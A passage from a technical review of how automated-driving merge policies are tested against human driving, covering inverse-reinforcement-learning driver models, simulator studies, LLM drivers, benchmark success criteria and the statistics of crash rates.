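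The language model also suggests improvements after each merge. For the optimising planners, it most often recommended more awareness of surrounding vehicles, which makes sense if they predict other cars' movements without allowing for how those cars react. It most often recommended smoother acceleration for the three learned methods. This may partly reflect the traffic, since a policy that adapts to cars with such uneven accelerations will have trouble driving smoothly itself.

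The paper has no scores from human drivers to compare with these. The ten experts rated merges but didn't drive any, so an average of 5.55 could be better or worse than what people achieve in the same jams. The paper includes one merge on a real road, which scored 7.6, but an automated test vehicle drove it. The vehicle merged into traffic moving at 2.7 m/s and never came closer than 6.2 m to another car, just outside the danger limit.

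A human baseline would not be hard to add. Drivers in AD4CHE were labelled friendly because somebody cut in front of them, so the recording contains many successful human manoeuvres in this kind of traffic. The researchers could calculate the same speeds, distances and jerk for the drivers who cut in and give the results to the language model. Many of these drivers would probably score badly, because the prompt sets a danger limit of 6 m.

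## Checking whether learned driving resembles human driving

A policy can merge as often as people do and keep the same average distance without driving like them. To check whether a policy drives like a person, researchers have to put both in the same situation and decide what counts as the same behaviour. Two groups who did this with similar models of highway driving reached very different conclusions.

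### A reward inferred from one lane change

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a driver model they had replicated from an automated-driving controller by Sadigh and colleagues. The controller uses the model to predict how a nearby human driver will respond to its actions, so if the model is wrong, the controller plans for the wrong response.

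The model relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Here the reward is a weighted sum:

R = θ₁·(v − v₀)² + θ₂·(lane) + θ₃·(road edge) + θ₄·(nearness)

In this formula, v is the car's speed and v₀ the driver's preferred speed, which the researchers set to the highest speed recorded for that driver. The lane term is highest in the centre of a lane, the road-edge term at the edge of the road, and the nearness term when another car is very close. The researchers choose these terms, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that make the driver's recorded movements most probable. For a sensible driver, θ₂ should be positive and the other three weights negative.

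Siebinga and colleagues took every single change to a left lane, 5,581 in all, from 57 of the 60 highD recordings. They left out the three recordings that show a ramp, as well as changes to the right, which drivers in Germany mostly make because they have to keep right when that lane is free. All the cases are therefore ordinary lane changes, not merges, and nothing in the reward represents a lane that is about to end.

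They fitted separate weights to each lane change, as if each came from a different driver. The procedure failed for 2,302 of them (41%). In nearly all of these, θ₁ was drifting towards a positive value, which describes a driver who likes to depart from the preferred speed. This may be because preferred speed was defined as the driver's own highest speed, so a driver who comes into view fast and then slows down behind a truck moves further and further from it.

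That left 3,279 fitted models. The test they faced was very easy. Each model drove a simulated car through the scene it had learned from, started where the human driver had started, and was given the future movements of all the neighbouring cars.

### The manoeuvre, then the control

The comparison has two stages. In the tactical stage, the researchers classify the simulated car's manoeuvre. They check first for a collision, then for leaving the road, then for a lane change, and count everything else as following the vehicle ahead. A lane change followed by a crash therefore counts as a collision.

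| Manoeuvre | Model | Recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 40.2% | 100% |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Collision | 26.7% | 0% |
| Off the road | 15.0% | 0% |

More than 41% of the runs ended in a collision or off the road, although neither happened in the training data. If failed fits also count as failures, the model reproduced the lane change in only 1,318 of 5,581 cases, or 24%.

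The operational stage covers only the runs that ended in a lane change or in following, and tests whether the car's control resembles a person's. For lane changes, Siebinga and colleagues compared human and model driving at the moment the car crosses the line. The time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, averaged 1.05 seconds for people and 0.85 for the model, or about 32 m and 26 m at 30 m/s. The inverse of time-to-collision, which is zero at equal speeds and rises as a collision gets closer, averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, equivalent to times-to-collision of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. The researchers call the differences substantial, but by their measure of effect size, both are small compared with the variation between individual lane changes.

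The difference in car-following is easier to see. People let the distance to the vehicle ahead drift back and forth around a preferred value. Most of the simulated cars that stayed in their lane did not do this and instead closed the gap until they were tailgating. The human examples are 55 other drives from highD, because none of the 5,581 drivers had stayed in their lane.

Many of the collisions come from the nearness term, which depends on the distance between two cars but not on how fast they are approaching each other. Suppose a driver pulls out 15 m in front of a car travelling at the same speed. The formula penalizes this as much as being 15 m behind a truck that is 10 m/s slower, although the gap is closing only in the second case. The fitting procedure can explain the lane change only by giving nearness very little weight. Even then, the formula doesn't reward moving closer to the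 car in the left lane, so the simulated car stays behind the truck, and the penalty for nearing the truck is too small to make it brake enough. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing the term with one based on time-to-collision.

The set-up probably also caused some of the failures. The model plans only five video frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 6 m. A person may pull into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck further on, but no choice of weights would make the model do that when it plans over such a short time. The neighbouring cars apparently kept to their recorded paths, so some of the 875 collisions may have happened only because those cars could not react. The researchers also allowed accelerations of up to 20 m/s², the highest value they found in highD, which is about twice the acceleration of gravity and presumably a measurement error.

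### A two-metre error on US-101

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged a broadly similar model much more favourably. They used NGSIM drives from US-101, and they didn't focus on ramp merges either.

In their model, a driver imagines several paths for the next five seconds, scores them and picks one, with better paths more likely to be picked. The candidate paths combine eleven final speeds with up to three lanes, the present one and its neighbours. The score covers speed, comfort, the time gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and collisions. It also includes an interaction term, the total braking that the path would force on other drivers. To estimate this braking, the researchers let the other cars follow their recorded paths until the tested car gets too close in front of one, and then IDM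 takes over.

"Human likeness" is measured as the distance in metres between the recorded driver's position after five seconds and the nearest end point among the model's three most likely paths, so a lower figure means a closer match.

| Model | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver, full model | 1.57 m | 2.07 m |
| Same, without the interaction term | 1.71 m | 2.20 m |
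| Same, but other cars never react | 1.53 m | 2.15 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers, full model | 2.23 m | 2.68 m |
| Same, without the interaction term | 2.47 m | 3.41 m |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | | 4.99 m |

Huang and colleagues conclude that courtesy matters in human driving, because the model gets worse without the interaction term. With separate weights for each driver, though, the term improves the result by only 13 cm, which is small compared with NGSIM's tracking errors. With shared weights, the difference is 73 cm in testing.

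Having three guesses helps the model a good deal, since IDM and the constant-speed model had only one each. The final speeds are 1 m/s apart, so the end points within a lane are about 2.5 m apart. If the three most likely paths are neighbours, a driver who ends up anywhere along a 7.5 m stretch of lane is within 1.25 m of one of them.

The test drives also overlap with the training drives. Each vehicle was in view for 50 to 70 seconds, which the researchers cut into 50 stretches of five seconds each. These add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap. In a 60-second drive, a new stretch would start about every 1.1 seconds and share nearly four seconds with the next one. The researchers picked 35 stretches at random for training and tested on the other 15, so the training data included most of what happened in nearly every test stretch. This may explain why the error rises by only half a metre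 between training and testing.

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the difference comes from the models. Huang and colleagues gave collisions a large, fixed penalty because this matched the recordings better than a learned weight. Their model therefore can't learn to give collisions little weight, as many of the highD models did. It can also hardly leave the road, because every candidate path ends in an existing lane. It looks five seconds ahead instead of a fifth of a second.

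The measures differ just as much. Final distance, the gap between where the simulated car and the person's car end up, can rank a crash as more human-like than a safe lane change. Suppose a person pulls out to pass a truck. One simulated car stays in its lane and hits the back of the truck, level with the person's car in the next lane. Another pulls out as the person did but ends up 5 m further along an open road. Lanes on US-101 are 3.66 m wide, so the crash has an error of about 3.7 m, while the safe lane change has an error of 5 m.

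Siebinga and colleagues warn about this and designed the tactical stage to catch such cases. But that stage still counts a lane change made several seconds late as the right manoeuvre, even though the final distance would be large.

The same model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their most likely paths led to a collision. Most of their five-second stretches also probably show a driver staying in lane, which is easy to predict.

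### Who goes first when two people merge

In both of these tests, the person's behaviour is a fixed recording. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) linked two simple driving simulators to study how two people settle a merge between them. Each of the nine pairs of participants merged 110 times.

Participants drove in pairs, looking down on two roads that joined at a single point. Each controlled one car with a gas and a brake pedal but couldn't steer, and neither had right of way. The cars started in a tunnel, where participants could watch both cars but not yet control their own. The researchers asked participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and the cars always started on a collision course. Participants couldn't see or hear each other, so they could communicate only through their driving.

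The researchers varied the difference in speed, up to 0.8 m/s, and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. Drivers with a larger projected headway were more likely to go first. At the same projected headway, the faster driver was less likely to go first, because a faster car starts further back to reach the same headway. By the researchers' formula, each extra metre of projected headway roughly triples the odds of going first, and a speed advantage of 0.8 m/s cuts them to about a fifteenth.

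In five of the ten conditions with an unequal start, the same side went first in every merge that didn't end in a collision, whoever was driving. Siebinga and colleagues therefore advise caution about labels such as "courteous" and "rude", which *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* uses. A follower who gives way may be polite, or may simply have been too far back to go first. The same caution applies to planners that estimate a driver's social type from a few seconds of movement.

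The researchers measured how hard a conflict was to settle by the time from leaving the tunnel until the cars were no longer on a collision course. This time was longest when neither driver had an advantage, and shortest when one was ahead and both had the same speed. In most merges, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control, so they had evidently formed matching ideas of who should go first while still in the tunnel.

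Participants also held the pedal in one position until something prompted them to choose another, rather than adjusting their speed continuously, so their speed graphs are made up of straight lines. Many driver models instead assume that people constantly minimise an objective function, which often includes the squared difference from a preferred speed, as in the highD model. Minimising such a function produces curved speed graphs. A planner that corrects its acceleration ten times a second could reach the same place at the same time as a person but vary its speed differently along the way.

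The experiment differs greatly from motorway driving. Participants saw the road from above, which makes speeds easier to judge, and after dozens of merges with the same partner, they may have learned what to expect. Even so, 28 of the 990 merges (2.8%) ended in a collision. Recordings of completed merges can't provide a human collision rate, though this one applies only to the simulator.

### Simulated drivers in the same experiment

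With these results as a reference, researchers can test a driver model on who goes first, how much room the drivers leave and how they use the pedals. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, built one in which each simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. The driver makes a plan for the next few seconds, aiming for comfort and a preferred speed.
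2. From the other car's position, speed and acceleration, the driver forms a belief about where that car will probably be.
3. The driver estimates the risk that the two cars will overlap.
4. If the risk exceeds a personal limit, the driver makes a new plan. Otherwise the old one stays in force, until the risk has been low for long enough to return to normal driving.

The last step produces the straight lines in the speed graph. Personal risk limits also explain why one driver in a pair may make nearly all the adjustments, since the driver with the lower limit reacts first.

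In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) gave the same task to two language models from 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them on the human data. Two separate copies of the same model drove the two cars. Once a second, each copy received the positions and speeds as text and returned a list of accelerations.

| | People | Risk-limit model | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
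|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 990 | 990 | 110 | 110 |
| Collisions | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 or 3.85 m | 4.8 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Effect of higher speed on going first | less likely | less likely, but weaker | no clear effect | more likely |

The two papers give different average gaps for the same human merges, 4.5 m and 3.85 m, so they probably measured them differently. The risk-limit model's 4.8 m is best compared with the 4.5 m, and the language models' figures with the 3.85 m.

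Gemini's average gap is within a centimetre of the human average, but it crashed nine times as often as people did. The average doesn't include Gemini's 28 collisions because Mohammad and colleagues leave collisions out, as the other studies of this experiment do. o3 never crashed, but it left more than twice as much room as people did, and both cars changed speed noticeably in 94.5% of its merges, compared with 53% for people.

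The risk-limit model comes closest to the human results, but Siebinga and colleagues fitted its limits to the same 18 drivers they compared it with. Predicting the behaviour of new drivers would be stronger evidence. The model also sometimes stops a car completely after a misunderstanding, which no participant did.

In *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025) extended the model to a motorway ramp with steering. They gave the merging driver a slightly lower risk limit to represent mainline traffic's right of way. The mainline car travelled at 100 km/h and started 20 to 40 m behind a merging car that was 20 to 40 km/h slower.

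Researchers simulated 900 merges and compared them with an older simulator study by Baumann and colleagues, in which people made a single decision about merging and no other driver responded to it. In both studies, the merging driver was more likely to go first when the initial gap was larger, and less likely when the speed difference was larger. But in three of the nine starting conditions, the simulated merging driver went first substantially more or less often than people did. TU Delft (2025) published the 900 merges as a dataset, but it can't serve as a human baseline because simulated drivers controlled both cars in every merge.

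### Ratings from the driver behind

A merge affects the following driver, but almost no test records that driver's opinion of it. The experts who scored merges for *Bench4Merge*, for example, judged them from data and video. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, had people in a driving simulator merge with a car driven by another person and with one driven by Sadigh and colleagues' controller. Besides merging success, they measured how safe participants felt, how demanding they found the task and how they rated the other car's driving. They conclude that these subjective measures reveal important differences in drivers' experience that technical measures miss.

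Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?*, studied which details of a merge matter to the driver being merged in front of. Their 25 participants, aged 21 to 65, wore a virtual-reality headset and drove a mainline car in slow traffic, 10 m behind a leader moving at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). A car in the merging lane drew alongside the gap, matched the leader's speed and signalled. Participants could make room or refuse. Afterwards they rated the merging car from 0 to 10 on how clear its intention was, how cooperative and reasonable it seemed, and how much they trusted it.

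Each participant went through 12 versions of the scene. The merging car started near the follower, in the middle of the gap or near the leader. When it started near the leader, it first had to drop back to a safe distance, and it braked at 0.5 or 2 m/s², one or three seconds after it had started to indicate. These four braking combinations and the other two starting positions made six behaviours, and the researchers ran each with merging sections of 100 m and 200 m.

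Participants found the car more cooperative and trusted it more when it braked gently. Its position did not significantly affect trust, but participants refused to let it in significantly more often when it waited close to them than when it waited near the leader. A merge test that records only whether the car got in would reveal the refusals but not the effect of braking, and log replay would reveal neither.

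Goto and Eder programmed the merging car's behaviour in advance and never had a person drive it, so the ratings don't show how human merging would have scored. The participants had also driven mainly in Britain, and drivers elsewhere may expect different behaviour.

Gentle braking also takes longer to open a gap. To drop back 4 m from a leader at constant speed, a car needs two seconds at 2 m/s² but four at 0.5 m/s². On the shorter section, ratings for hard braking hardly changed, although Goto and Eder had expected followers to be more forgiving of it when the lane was about to end. Trust in the gently braking car fell. With 200 m of lane, participants already trusted the car somewhat less if it waited three seconds before braking gently, and with only 100 m they also found that wait less reasonable.

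## What the success rates and human comparisons measure

The merging experiments differ in which recordings they use, how they move the other cars and how they define success. The table compares the main ones.

| Experiment | Recording | Test merges | Other cars | Success criterion | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishi and colleagues | NGSIM, I-80 | 637 | Apparently log replay | No definition; in the method paper, between leader and follower at the merging point | 92% | Learned controller aiming for the human's gap |
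| Triest and colleagues, two-level policy | NGSIM, both sites | 127 | Log replay | 50 m past the merge point without a collision | 4.2% collisions | None |
| Yan and Liu, trained together | NGSIM, I-80 | 100 | Log replay | No collision | 0 collisions | Recorded drivers' distance, speed and comfort |
| Mushuang Liu and colleagues | NGSIM, I-80 | 10 | Log replay | Completed merge | 10 of 10 | Recorded drivers' smallest distance and speed |
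| Older forced-merge planner (2021) | NGSIM, US-101 | 198 | Log replay | Merge without a collision | 97.5% | None |
| Xiao Li and colleagues, both planners | highD, one ramp | 75 | Log replay | On the mainline before the ramp ends, without a collision | 100% | Recorded drivers' merge times |
| Zhang and colleagues, GT-BMPC | INTERACTION | 100 four-second scenes | Log replay, then IDM | No collision | 0 collisions in both | Distance from the recorded path |
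| Jinning Li and colleagues | INTERACTION | 200 | Apparently log replay | No overlap with another car | 95% | None |
| DAROM, recurrent network | Traffic counts from NGSIM | No recorded merges | SUMO's formulas | Merge without a collision | 99.8% in hard traffic | None |
| *Bench4Merge*, reinforcement learning | Starting scenes from AD4CHE | No number given | Learned model | No definition | 35% to 55% | None; experts rated automated merges |

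The methods can't be ranked by their success rates, because the test conditions differed. The 100% success rate comes from about half an hour of traffic at one German ramp, and the 35% rate comes from Chinese traffic jams with simulated drivers. Half of the experiments have no human baseline. In the other half, no recorded driver could have crashed, because the test merges had all ended safely.

### One policy, several success rates

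Suppose a policy attempts 100 merges. In 90 of them, it joins the mainline and drives on safely. In four, it enters the gap but hits the leader two seconds later. In the remaining six, it stops at the end of the acceleration lane without touching anyone. Its success rate depends on the criterion:

- 96% if the ego vehicle only has to avoid overlapping another car, as in the test by Jinning Li and colleagues. The six cars stuck on the ramp count as successes.
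- 94% if it has to be between the leader and the follower at the merging point. The four later crashes count as successes.
- 90% if it has to get 50 m past the merge point in the mainline lane.
- 96% again if the researchers leave no-merges out of the total, since 90 of the other 94 attempts succeeded.

If success means reaching the mainline before the end of the road without a collision, the success rate is 90% or 94%, depending on how long the test continues after the ego vehicle joins the mainline.

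In one of the four crashes, the ego vehicle might pass the merge point at 11 m/s, 6 m behind a leader travelling at 8 m/s, and not brake. It would hit the leader two seconds later, 22 m past the merge point. It would pass a test that ends at the merge point but fail one that continues for another 50 m. In a four-second scene, the result would depend on when the vehicle reaches the merge point. If it gets there after three seconds, it passes because the scene ends one second before the crash.

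A criterion can also be strict in one way and lenient in another. In their simulated traffic, Lin and colleagues count any distance under 2.5 m as a collision and follow the ego vehicle for 100 m after the merge point. But they also count a merge as successful no matter how hard the mainline cars have to brake, even if the follower has to make an emergency stop at up to 9 m/s².

*nuPlan-R* counts a drive as successful if its composite score is above zero. The score is zero if the car has a severe collision or makes very little progress, so the six cars stuck on the ramp would probably fail. The benchmark also reports how often a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure, including safety, comfort and efficiency. A merge test could do the same, and it should at least report the numbers of merges, collisions and no-merges separately.

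### What each human baseline can answer

Researchers have compared automated driving with people in six main ways, and each answers a different question.

Nishi and colleagues used the same controller to merge into the gap the human chose, so their comparison tests only whether the policy chooses gaps as well as people do. Comparing the policy's time and margins with the recorded driver's shows whether the policy merged sooner or left more room from the same starting point.

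Distance from the recorded path measures how closely the policy repeated what one person did, even if that person drove badly. In an example from *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning for city driving, a recorded driver speeds, and two planners that learned from recordings also speed.

Distance from the recorded path also seems to be a poor guide to driving quality. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on nuPlan's recordings, evaluated 151 planners with distance-based scores and with its own score for safety, progress and comfort, and compared both with closed-loop test results. Its own score matched those results better for every type of planner, even though most of the tests used log replay, which favours planners that stay close to the recorded path.

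Comparing the type of manoeuvre, as Siebinga and colleagues did for lane changes, shows whether the model made the same basic decision as the person. For merging, the categories could be going ahead of the follower, going behind it, failing to merge and crashing.

Expert scores measure how good the driving looks to an observer. They provide a human baseline only if the same experts also rate merges by human drivers, preferably without knowing whether a person or the policy was driving.

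WOD-E2E, a benchmark built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses human ratings differently. As *SimWAM* (2026) describes it, each scene has three reference trajectories that people rated from 0 to 10, and a plan's score depends on how close it comes to them. For a merge, the three references could be merging ahead of the follower, merging behind it, and waiting for the next gap, so a policy wouldn't lose points just for choosing a different gap from the recorded driver. By the paper's formula, a plan that isn't close to any reference still gets at least 4 points. This minimum keeps good but unusual plans from scoring very low, but it may do the same for bad plans.

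Ratings from the drivers behind a merging car show how they experienced the merge. Collecting these ratings requires live participants, as in the simulator study by Scarì and colleagues, because researchers can't question the drivers in recorded traffic.

None of the six shows whether a policy crashes less often than people do.

### Running the recorded driver through the same test

Researchers could easily run any replay test on the recorded driver too, by moving the ego vehicle along the recorded path and applying the same collision check and end point as for the policy. The success rate should be close to 100%, since the recorded path is safe in replay.

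Running the recorded paths through the same test would measure how often it counts a safe merge as a failure, not how well people merge. If the recorded paths fail in three of 127 merges because tracking errors make two cars overlap, up to three of the policy's roughly five collisions could have the same cause. The researchers could then report the policy's result with and without those merges.

The run would also show whether a collision criterion suits the traffic. Drivers in a standing queue often leave only about 2 m to the car ahead. Lin and colleagues' 2.5 m limit is reasonable for the fast traffic they simulated, but applying it to I-80 at rush hour would probably mean counting collisions for many drivers who never touched another car.

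Replaying the recorded path can't reveal collisions caused by followers that don't brake, because the ego vehicle is never where they would need to brake. A second run could delay the recorded driver by half a second, which would put the car about 4 m further back at 8 m/s. Most followers on a real road would easily adjust to this. If the delayed drivers collided in 5% of replayed merges, a policy's collision rate of 4.2% would be hard to distinguish from an artefact of replay.

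*NAVSIM* is a precedent for scoring people and planners with the same formula. A planner receives camera and lidar data from one moment and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. The simulator then drives that trajectory among replayed cars and calculates

score = (no collision) · (on the road) · (5·progress + 5·time-to-collision + 2·comfort) / 12

Each item is scored between 0 and 1. On a test set of about 12,000 samples, the recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 overall. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, and 99.9 for comfort, but only 87.5 for progress. The benchmark measures progress against the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover, so the drivers lose almost all of the missing 5.2 points by being slower than that planner.

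The human score is also high partly because the benchmark's developers removed scenes in which the recorded driver scored below 80, in part to get rid of wrongly placed vehicles. They also removed scenes that were too easy, in which a car holding its speed and heading scored above 80. Together, these steps raised the human score from 91 to about 95 and lowered the constant-speed car's score from 79 to just over 20. A merge test that dropped failed human runs should report how many it dropped.

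Planners have come close to the human score. *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5, just below the recorded drivers' 94.8. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) reports 95.5, against 94.7 for the drivers, but that result combines the drivers' own trajectories with its method and is not the score of a planner alone. The whole gain comes from progress, which rises from 87.4 to 89.6, while comfort falls slightly. The human drivers already have full marks for avoiding collisions, so a score "above human level" here only means covering a little more distance in four seconds.

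The benchmark's second version has more items and a filter for human violations. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the planner automatically gets full marks on any item where the recorded driver scores zero. This makes sense when an error in the map or the recording causes the violation, but in a merge it could excuse driving much worse than the human's. If the driver left a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds and the limit was two seconds, a policy that left 0.3 seconds would still get full marks.

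Settings like this one also change the human baseline. *AutoDrive-P3* (2026) lists two human scores for the second version, 90.3 and 94.5, apparently without and with the filter. *EponaX* (2026) lists 97.9 with the filter. The human scores therefore vary by more than seven points for the same driving, and the filter can't explain all of that difference, because one item, apparently progress, is also about ten points higher in *EponaX*.

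Recorded human drives should serve as a baseline only in replayed traffic, because their fixed paths can't adapt to cars that react. On one of nuPlan's test sets, *Plan-R1* reports that recorded drivers score 93.5 points in replayed traffic and 80.3 among reactive cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, report 91.3 and 90.6 for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which is about two points below the recorded drivers in replayed traffic and ten points above them in reactive traffic. A fair human baseline in reactive traffic would need people driving in a simulator.

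### How far 75, 127 or 637 merges go

If a policy fails in a share p of all merges, the chance that it gets through n merges without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the merges are independent. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a planner succeeds in all 75 merges from highD, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3.9%. A planner that fails in one merge out of 26 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. With 100 merges the limit is 3%, and with ten it is 26%.

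The older planner failed in 5 of 198 merges, a success rate of 97.5%. That result is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.8% and 5.8%. Even if the traffic had been equally difficult, the newer planners, which succeeded in 100% of their merges, could therefore have the same true failure rate as the older one.

The two-level policy's 4.2% collision rate is about five collisions in 127 merges, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 9%. Triest and colleagues tested each method with ten random seeds, which makes 1,270 runs, but each seed used the same 127 merges. With 1,270 independent merges, the range would shrink to about 3% to 5%. If five of the 127 are so difficult that the policy always crashes, ten seeds produce 50 collisions but no new information about how common such merges are. Varying the seed measures how much the result depends on chance in training.

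Comparing two methods on the same merges is more informative, because it doesn't matter how difficult the merges are on average. The graphical model collided in about 13 of the 127 merges and the two-level policy in about five. If all five are among the 13, the graphical model alone crashed in eight merges and the two-level policy alone in none. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of collisions don't overlap, the split is 13 to 5, and equally good methods would differ that much about 10% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many merges both methods crashed in, but the paper gives only each method's total.

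Merges from one recording aren't fully independent either, because neighbouring events share cars, traffic density and sometimes a tracking error. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)·r

where m is the number of merges in a group and r is how strongly outcomes within a group correlate. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 637 merges on I-80 are worth about 227 independent ones. The margin around the 92% then grows from about two points to three and a half. The same correction would raise the limit for the 75 perfect merges from about 4% to 11%. These values of m and r are only an illustration, since nobody has published them for these tests.

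*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) calculates each uncertainty range for nuPlan twice, once treating every scene as independent and once treating every log, or continuous recording, as one unit. In reactive traffic, one planner's improvement of 0.025 has a range of 0.013 to 0.036 by scene and 0.011 to 0.037 by log. The difference is small here but could be larger for merging, where hundreds of tests come from a single ramp. With data from only one ramp, no such calculation can show how the policy would perform at another.

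Researchers would need about 30,000 independent merges without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one merge in 10,000. If the policy failed once, they would need about 47,000. Recording 30,000 merges would take 35 hours of video at the rate of merging on I-80. Getting that many from exiD would take nearly eight times as much data as Yang Li and colleagues analyzed from four of its sites.

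A simulator can easily run thousands of merges. Some of Lin and colleagues' policies had no collisions in about 19,000 simulated merges, which puts the upper limit on their collision rate at about one in 6,300. But that limit applies to merges among simulated drivers, and even a million more wouldn't show how real drivers behave. With log replay, too, adding merges stops helping beyond a certain point. If followers that can't brake cause one false collision in every 500 merges, even a perfect policy will appear to fail at that rate.

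### How often people crash while merging

A human crash rate per merge is hard to find because the police record crashes, but usually nobody records the merges that go well. The 2.8% collision rate from the coupled driving simulator applies to drivers who always started on a collision course, so it can't represent ordinary merging. The merges in exiD only give an upper limit on the crash rate, about one in 1,300 merges.

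Lin and colleagues cite nearly 300,000 merging accidents a year in the United States, 50,000 of them fatal. They attribute these figures to the Department of Transportation, but their reference is a law firm's blog. The number of fatal accidents can't be right, because fewer than 50,000 people a year die in American road accidents of all kinds. That makes the total doubtful too, but it can still serve for a rough estimate.

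If the roughly 230 million licensed drivers in the United States each merge onto a motorway three times a week, they make about 36 billion merges a year, and 300,000 crashes a year would be one in every 120,000 merges. If this estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the rate is between one in 12,000 and one in 1.2 million. Showing that a policy matches a rate of one in 120,000 would take about 360,000 merges without a crash, or more than 400 hours of traffic like that on I-80.

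A driver who merged three times a week and collided in 4.2% of merges would crash about once every eight weeks. The perfect result on 75 merges does not rule out a collision rate almost that high.

Accident statistics miss many light contacts, while a simulator counts any overlap between vehicles as a collision. Some of the simulated collisions may also be ones that a real following driver would have prevented. But the policy's 4.2% collision rate is about 5,000 times the estimated human rate, so even if nine out of ten of those collisions were artefacts, the policy would still crash hundreds of times as often as people do.
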